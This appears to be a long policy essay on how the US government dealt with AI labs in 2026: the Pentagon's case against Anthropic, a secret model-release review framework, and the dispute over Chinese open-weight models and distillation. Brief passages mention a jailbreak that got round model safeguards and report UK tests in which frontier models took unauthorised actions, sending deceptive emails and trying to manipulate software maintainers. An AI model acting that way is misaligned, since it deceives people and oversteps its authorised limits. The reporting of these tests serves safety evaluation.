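The Pentagon had a serious objection to Anthropic's terms. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company had told negotiators that the military would have to call it in real time for an exception, and no commander would want to depend on that call. But the limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model already in service.

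On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the first would have labelled it a danger.

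Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would go on serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of Anthropic's contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

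### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first, from 2010, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Hegseth had misused it. The court also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The court stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

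The government had conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On that evidence, replacing Claude with another company's black box would leave the technical risk unchanged, so the answer to one of the five questions set out earlier, whether the measure addresses the stated danger, is no. The remaining reason for the measure was the Pentagon's distrust of the company.

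Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. By then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the court's order, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a war.

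On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinions. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, rather than for supporting AI regulation.

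Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception or subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in the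 executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless a court rules otherwise.

The dispute is evidence against the simple claim that federal support captures the state. Anthropic had an award worth up to $200 million, a top-secret clearance and two years of praise from its government customers, but these did not protect it. The government's leverage came largely from the many companies that sell to it and also buy from Anthropic. Anthropic feared that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the award. A lab in that position has a strong reason to do what officials want.

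Others in the industry seem to have feared the precedent more than they welcomed the removal of a competitor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

### Replacing Claude

The claim that a state is exposed when it relies on few suppliers has more support, though the exposure varied widely between agencies. Many civilian agencies could switch Claude off quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The military needed much longer because Claude was running on classified networks inside Maven, a set of tools from the contractor Palantir. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

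Contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members would have to re-engineer products that contained Claude's work, without clear guidance on what the rules required. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label.

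Government lawyers later described the first designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. But cautious contractors may avoid Claude even where the ban doesn't apply. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

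Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, according to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. An agency has limited use for a list of alternative suppliers when only one company has the model it wants.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX by then included xAI, and Reflection is an Nvidia-backed startup. Some of the companies were still settling details, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael said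 the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He added that the department had deliberately included open-source developers, which was new for it.

### Whether several large suppliers are enough

Defenders of these contracts can say that the government has spread its business widely. It gave four rivals contracts with equal ceilings in 2025 and signed up eight companies in 2026. In its announcement, the Pentagon said it wanted a system that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). The military is better placed than it was in February, because if it quarrels with one supplier again, it should have others on the same networks. It can also make them compete on price.

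The Pentagon has less choice than the number eight suggests, however. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, which mainly run the computers. The agreements also permit every "lawful operational use", so the Pentagon buys from several suppliers on similar terms. A developer that wants firmer limits would have to give them up or go without an agreement.

Outsiders cannot easily check how open the competition was. In July 2026 Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full contracts, and whether any of the eight companies had received terms that he had not offered Anthropic. She doubted that "vendor lock" fully explained the new deals, because officials reportedly hoped they would push Anthropic to give way. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. That award may show that a newcomer can enter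 without a long record, or that officials can pick one for reasons they do not publish, or both.

Buying from large suppliers has practical advantages. The department says more than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had used its AI tools within five months. Serving them on secret networks requires secure data centres, staff with security clearances, and money to train new models when the old ones fall behind. Buying from dozens of small developers would also multiply the testing officials must do before each model goes into service.

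The company that builds the model does not have to meet all of these needs itself. The Pentagon used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and a smaller developer could reach the military in the same way if a large host agreed to carry its model. The host then influences who can compete, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all run large cloud services and sell their own models.

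## Federal control over model releases in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the government's own purchases. In June 2026 the Trump administration began to influence when the leading labs could release their models to everyone else, although Congress had passed no law giving it that role.

The change began with Mythos, which Anthropic released in April only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Officials then drafted an executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order requires agencies to maintain a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

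The order also gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public could wait longer than a month.

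Earlier drafts of the executive order had a 90-day window, which was cut to 30 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey called the cut "a minor win" for the technology industry and its advocates, such as David Sacks. Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, added that the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

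On paper, the order rules this out. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without statutory authority, and the order invoked none.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to restrict access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its older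 models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that recalling a model for so narrow a weakness would halt almost all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic has a strong interest in playing the problem down, but if its account is accurate, the directive removed one product while other models with the same ability stayed on sale.

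The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, these rules fit an AI service poorly, because a model's future outputs do not exist yet and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access to them is not a release. Officials could in principle have put the models on the list of controlled items, but the category meant for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had itself rescinded in May 2025.

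Officials had reason to worry about models of this kind. In April, Anthropic itself had thought Mythos too dangerous for general release. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and trying to manipulate software maintainers. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The tests came too late to justify the June directive, but they make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented.

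The two models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security, according to Fortune (2026).

### A request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, whose names it had shared with the government.

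OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it did not want the restriction. Altman described it as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The Information reported that Altman had told staff that going along with the request was the best route to a wide release. The administration allowed a wide release on 8 July.

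### What the framework contains

On 4 August White House staff showed the finished framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The public knows its contents mainly through people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these terms:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither of those conditions has a clear definition.
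- A developer may submit a model for review for up to 30 days, preferably in a form close to the one it plans to release.
- During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of government carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts an open-weight model after its release.

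The limit on employees could hinder labs, since they use their unreleased models for their own research. Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the limit also covers a danger that many earlier proposals missed.

The administration has not published the framework, the threshold for a covered model or the list of trusted partners. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework under the freedom-of-information law (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded with 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US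 AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires a licence but a developer cannot in practice release a model without official consent. Conner (2026) used the term in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

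Conner's argument depends on the order of events. Ten days after promising that there would be no licensing, the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI knew this when it then received a "voluntary" request. When officials later approved the wide release of GPT-5.6, they were doing what a licensing office does. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that one president can set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide the release date, all in secret and without a clear way to challenge those decisions in court.

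People with very different politics agree that the arrangement amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, which opposes most AI regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball had predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay of 26 June 2026, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

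The label fits June better than the months that followed. Officials restricted two companies' models within two weeks, but both restrictions ended by early July, and OpenAI had released another model, Astra, by early September. A developer that ignored the framework might still face only official displeasure, but no leading lab could count on that after 12 June.

### How secret criteria could favour insiders

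Most smaller and open-source developers were absent from the administration's discussions, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The companies that attended could ask officials about their concerns and build the right safeguards before submitting a model. A newcomer might learn of those concerns only after officials objected to its launch. A published rule can also burden small firms, but they can read it beforehand.

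Vague terms add to this advantage. If "state-of-the-art" is undefined, a developer finds out whether its model qualifies by asking officials. This is easier for a company that already has security clearances and government contacts through its federal contracts.

The choice of trusted partners could spread the advantage to the labs' customers. The roughly 20 companies that received GPT-5.6 on 26 June could start building products and fixing their own security flaws while competitors waited. Giving some companies early access makes sense, since network defenders need time to prepare before attackers get the same tool. But with no published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose a partner because it runs a power grid or because it has friends in the White House. Conner gives two hypothetical examples: officials could give one political party early access before an election,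 or hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

On 9 September, more than two dozen groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for national security.

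The exemption for open-weight models fits this account less well, because it spares their developers the delay, which should help companies that are trying to catch up. Some of those developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with apparent government approval. That could happen, particularly among banks and hospitals, but it is a prediction, whereas the exemption already helps open-weight developers. The exemption also weakens the safety argument for review, because an open-weight model with the same hacking skills would escape review and nobody could recall it.

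Big companies' influence may even have helped open models in this case. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of every kind, took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open source, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing does not show that he secured the exemption.

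### The leaders lost first

The measures of June 2026 affected Anthropic and then OpenAI, while less advanced developers carried on as before. This was the opposite of what happens when leading firms use regulation to raise their rivals' costs.

Ball has explained that even a short delay is expensive for a leading lab because it earns most of its return on a new model in the few months before rivals catch up. For example, a model might put a lab four months ahead and bring in an extra $1 billion for each of those months. If the lab has to wait one month while its rivals keep working, it loses a quarter of that extra income after it has already paid for the training. A company without a lead would not lose this income.

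How much a developer loses from a delayed release depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. If officials held up every frontier model for the same 30 days, the leader would keep most of its advantage over its rivals. It would lose ground only to developers outside the system, such as foreign companies and those that publish open weights. Case-by-case decisions are more dangerous because they can change which developer leads. For 19 days Anthropic could not sell its best models, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 and prepared its successor. Any lab would be frightened of officials using this power against it, but would find it useful if they used it against a competitor.

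Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture, also objected to restricting access to the models. His position was consistent, and events partly support it, since Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos prompted the executive order. But they do not support the accusation that Anthropic had a sophisticated strategy for its own gain, because Anthropic was the first company to suffer. Anthropic had said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that the directive met none of those standards.

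### The effect on other countries

The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched its models off for everyone, so American customers lost them too. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality at once, American companies could have kept Fable 5 while their foreign competitors lost it.

Britain took this seriously, partly because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and British users lost access anyway. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies. Times Higher Education described this risk for researchers in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Saran argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) that Britain could not rely on its allies and should fund startups and build more of the technology itself.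 The British government has also reviewed what losing access to American models would cost.

The answer depends heavily on what alternatives are available. In June a British company could fall back on an older Claude model or on one of OpenAI's. If an order covered every leading American developer, the company would have only services from other countries and open-weight models, which would keep running on its own computers regardless of what the US government decided. The August framework did little to settle the matter, since it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a broader shift is under way, in which governments treat access to frontier models as a security matter and decide it outside open politics.

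### Capture, state control or both

The events of June look like state control, since the government acted against the two companies' wishes and both objected publicly. Some of the disorder may not have been strategic. In *Locked Down*, Leicht attributes such restrictions to innocuous decisions by labs and "mad executive scrambles" rather than to malice.

The August framework leaves more room for capture. Officials wrote it with little outside scrutiny, then explained it to the firms it covers when most of those firms' smaller competitors were absent. This does not prove that the firms shaped it to suit themselves, and a lab would be unlikely to ask for stricter limits on staff access. But officials who depend on the same few companies for information about new models, and meet them before every launch, may gradually come to see the risks as those companies do.

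The Civil Aeronautics Board both constrained the established airlines and kept newcomers out. So far in 2026, the administration has constrained the leading AI developers but has not kept newcomers out. A startup can still publish an open-weight model or sell a less advanced closed one without review. It would face review only when its closed model reached the frontier, and the officials reviewing it would already know its competitors well and would apply a standard it had never seen.

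Officials could lower that barrier by telling developers whether a review applies to them. Tech Policy Press suggests that they publish criteria for this, based on computing power or capability, and keep the hacking benchmarks classified. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump signed with leading companies on 29 September, did not make the framework public.

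## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5 came back on sale, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. People could use it only through a paid service until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model to date.

It was also the strongest. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, K3 came third on an overall index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a ranking of models that write web pages. Moonshot acknowledged that the two American models were still better overall. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, judged it at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and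 $15 per million output tokens, somewhat less than its American rivals. But K3 tended to use many tokens, which could cancel the saving, and on one word-puzzle test it cost more to run than Fable 5.

On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that put K3's cyber skills well below those of other frontier models. But thezvi found no sign of safeguards against misuse, and anyone who downloaded the weights could have removed any safeguards anyway. The commercial threat to the American labs was more immediate, since their customers could now run a nearly comparable model on their own computers.

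### Who asked for restrictions

On 19 July David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. The claim that American labs had asked for one came from a single anonymous person close to the administration, who said that leading labs "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. "Allies" could mean investors, think tanks or former employees.

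Other reporters found evidence of lobbying, though not necessarily for a ban. The New York Times spoke to more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The Information reported that the two labs were raising alarms about Chinese open models and lobbying for the coming federal framework to cover competitors that lagged behind them, such as Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Some of those competitors wanted officials to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic.

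In public, both companies had warned about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but neither had called for a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both statements could be true even if the Times is right, because a company can press for sanctions on particular Chinese developers without seeking a ban on open weights. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the companies lobbied for some kind of restriction, but the claim that they asked for a ban remains an allegation.

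The labs' opponents lobbied too. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued for open models in private messages and calls, fearing that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House and lock in their own market position. The executives also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

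### What the government decided

Officials had considered four measures in 2025. Two were to issue an official advisory about Chinese labs and to put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The White House also considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach, and Commerce drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all four, according to Axios, but some of those colleagues had left by July 2026.

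On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation crossed into theft. Senior officials, including Bessent, discussed those options and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The officials backed off after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive.

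*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had put none of the developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower limits on government purchasing. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon exclude models from ten named Chinese developers, as well as models substantially derived from them. An American startup that adapted K3 could then lose its federal customers, even if it ran the model entirely on American computers.

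In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described it as a "name and shame" approach that would avoid new restrictions. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. American companies can still legally download and use K3.

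*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that a real ban would also face legal obstacles. An Entity List designation limits what Americans may export to a listed company, but does not stop them from downloading a file the company has published. The president's emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has a stronger legal position when it restricts services and transactions, such as cloud hosting or its own purchases.

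### Ball's prediction

Dean Ball had suggested on 17 July that officials wouldn't need a ban. Ball, whose work on regulating companies instead of models came up earlier, had been an AI adviser in the Trump White House and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In a post on X, which onusoz (2026) republished in full, he guessed that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese models. He wrote that it could direct every agency to issue soft law, which is official guidance or warnings that change behaviour without binding rules. His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin saying that Chinese models might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an attacker to get in.

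Ball wrote that such a warning "needn't be that well justified" and would only have to create enough doubt for "every regulated enterprise" to back off. He thought officials would not want to frighten the big cloud companies out of hosting the models, because startups would then turn to less reputable providers.

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer. Ball replied that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* also reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official from the Anthropic dispute, had attacked Ball in insulting terms. Ball had pointed out that the Pentagon and other agencies already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, which sent a message to regulated companies. Michael replied that this had happened through a "democratic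 process".

The wording of the post supports Ball, since the passage begins with "I would guess" and ends with his assumption that officials will use some version of the tactic. He also praised K3 in the post and wrote that he might accept the small added risk of open-weight models at its level. But he described a "happy middle ground" without saying that the tactic would be wrong, so Sacks had some reason to misread him. The post is not evidence that OpenAI asked for such warnings.

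### How a warning could work like a ban

Soft law could push a competitor out of much of the market in five steps.

1. An agency warns that Chinese models may contain hidden weaknesses. Because it forbids nothing, it can act on weaker evidence than a ban would need.

2. A bank that uses K3 considers how its examiners will react. Suppose the model saves it $800,000 a year, and a dispute with examiners would cost $50 million. If the bank puts the yearly chance of a dispute at 0.2%, the expected cost is $100,000 and it keeps the model. If the warning raises that chance to 2%, the expected cost is $1 million and it drops the model.

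3. The bank asks its software suppliers whether they use Chinese models. A supplier that does not want to maintain two versions of its product removes K3 for all its customers, including those that no bank examiner supervises.

4. As demand falls, cloud companies have less reason to host the model. Startups that lack their own computers then find it harder to use. Ball expected officials to try to stop short of this, but they might not be able to control how far the effect spreads.

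5. Moonshot has little to challenge in court. American judges generally review final agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a bulletin that only advises caution often does not qualify. The bank made its own choice, so no official has to defend it.

Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's formal designations in court when the Pentagon excluded it, but a developer has no such recourse when customers quietly stop using its model. Stout calls Ball's scenario protectionism without the usual burden of proof, because a government bringing a trade case against cheap imports has to show underpricing and injury.

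The earlier price model suggests that the American closed labs would gain most if customers had few other options. Axios reported that American open-weight alternatives were still limited in July, so many of Moonshot's lost customers would probably have gone to closed models.

Some of the pressure Ball described already exists. Two Republican committee chairs in the House have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Asked about the disclosure plan, Airbnb stressed that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". But the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures may reveal little about usage at banks or hospitals, where a warning would have the most effect.

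If an agency found a backdoor in a popular model, warning companies immediately would be better than waiting a year for a formal rule. The agency could make such warnings harder to abuse by publishing its evidence, letting the developer respond, and testing American models for the same weakness.

### Anthropic's three measures

Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights. Amodei, who disputed the letter's safety claims, set out the company's position on 27 July. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

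His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. In his view, this danger would exist whether or not that government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also worried about cyber and biological attacks, where he thought open-weight models might carry more risk because developers cannot monitor or recall them.

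Amodei asked for three measures:

- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

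Chip controls would cost Anthropic little directly. Nvidia and Chinese developers, some of which compete with Anthropic, would bear the cost. That does not make the policy wrong, and the policy fits his main fear well, since a country with fewer chips has more trouble training a powerful model, whether open or secret. The government moved in this direction in November, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, and overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule followed a scandal over suspected chip smuggling, so it can be explained without Anthropic's lobbying.

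The request for action against distillation invites the most suspicion because such action would protect Anthropic's own product. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that the request could indirectly exclude Anthropic's main open-weight competitors, if officials barred Chinese models based on unproven accusations. It suggests that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing goods from the country after hearing both sides.

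Testing is the only one of the three that would directly constrain Anthropic, and the Just Security essay supports it. But it would affect developers unequally, because the developer of a closed model that fails can add filters to the service or limit access, while someone releasing open weights cannot rely on either. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open weights safer. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without such cooperation, an American test could keep K3 off American clouds while attackers downloaded it elsewhere.

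### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique in which a developer trains a smaller model to give answers similar to a larger one's. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. Kratsios accepted that distillation was legitimate but objected to competitors doing it covertly and on an industrial scale, using false accounts to collect answers against the owner's terms. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of taking more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

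Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. The timing also counts against the accusation about Fable 5, which was on sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, three in June and 15 in July. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably not contributed to K3. Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models, and thezvi thought distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but accounted for nowhere near all of it. Even Ball, at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

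Before K3 came out, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that distillation "is largely a regulatory capture campaign at this point", because the only solutions under discussion would greatly benefit the companies pushing for them. In his account, Anthropic sold access to foreign users, later cut them off, and then recommended government action while publishing little technical evidence. He also asked why a company with such powerful AI could not secure its own service, and argued that if it couldn't, it should not offer dangerous capabilities through that service.

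Lambert's case partly depends on treating Anthropic's request as effectively a ban. He reasons that products built on open models need those models to keep improving, so cutting off the Chinese developers would wreck the American businesses that depend on them. Anthropic has not asked for a ban, though sanctions on Moonshot could have much the same result. Lambert has spent years building open models and has a stake in the outcome. He concedes that Anthropic's campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern, and that open models as capable as Mythos will pose a real problem.

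The security case does not depend on Anthropic's profits. If distillation saves computing, it lets Chinese developers get around part of the chip controls. Amodei claimed that distillation could not put China ahead but could bring its best models to within a few months of America's. Another worry is dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, with China giving the weights away, selling the technology around them and ending up controlling what its customers rely on. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, so it would depend on China mostly for updates and supporting services.

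Policing distillation may also be too hard for one company. In April an analyst told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that it would help if American labs shared information and the government coordinated their efforts, because the labs have to pick out unauthorised distillation from a vast number of legitimate requests. If one lab secures its service, the copiers may switch to a competitor's.

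In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning text that copiers could extract from Claude. It had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, built a system to detect bulk extraction and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It did this without sanctions on anyone, much as Lambert had said a lab should. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

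But the defences also seem to have hurt Chinese developers, which suggests that distillation had been helping them more than Lambert thought. The Chinese lab Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), added that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. American companies that build on these models would then get fewer improvements, even without a ban.

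### Does regulation concentrate power?

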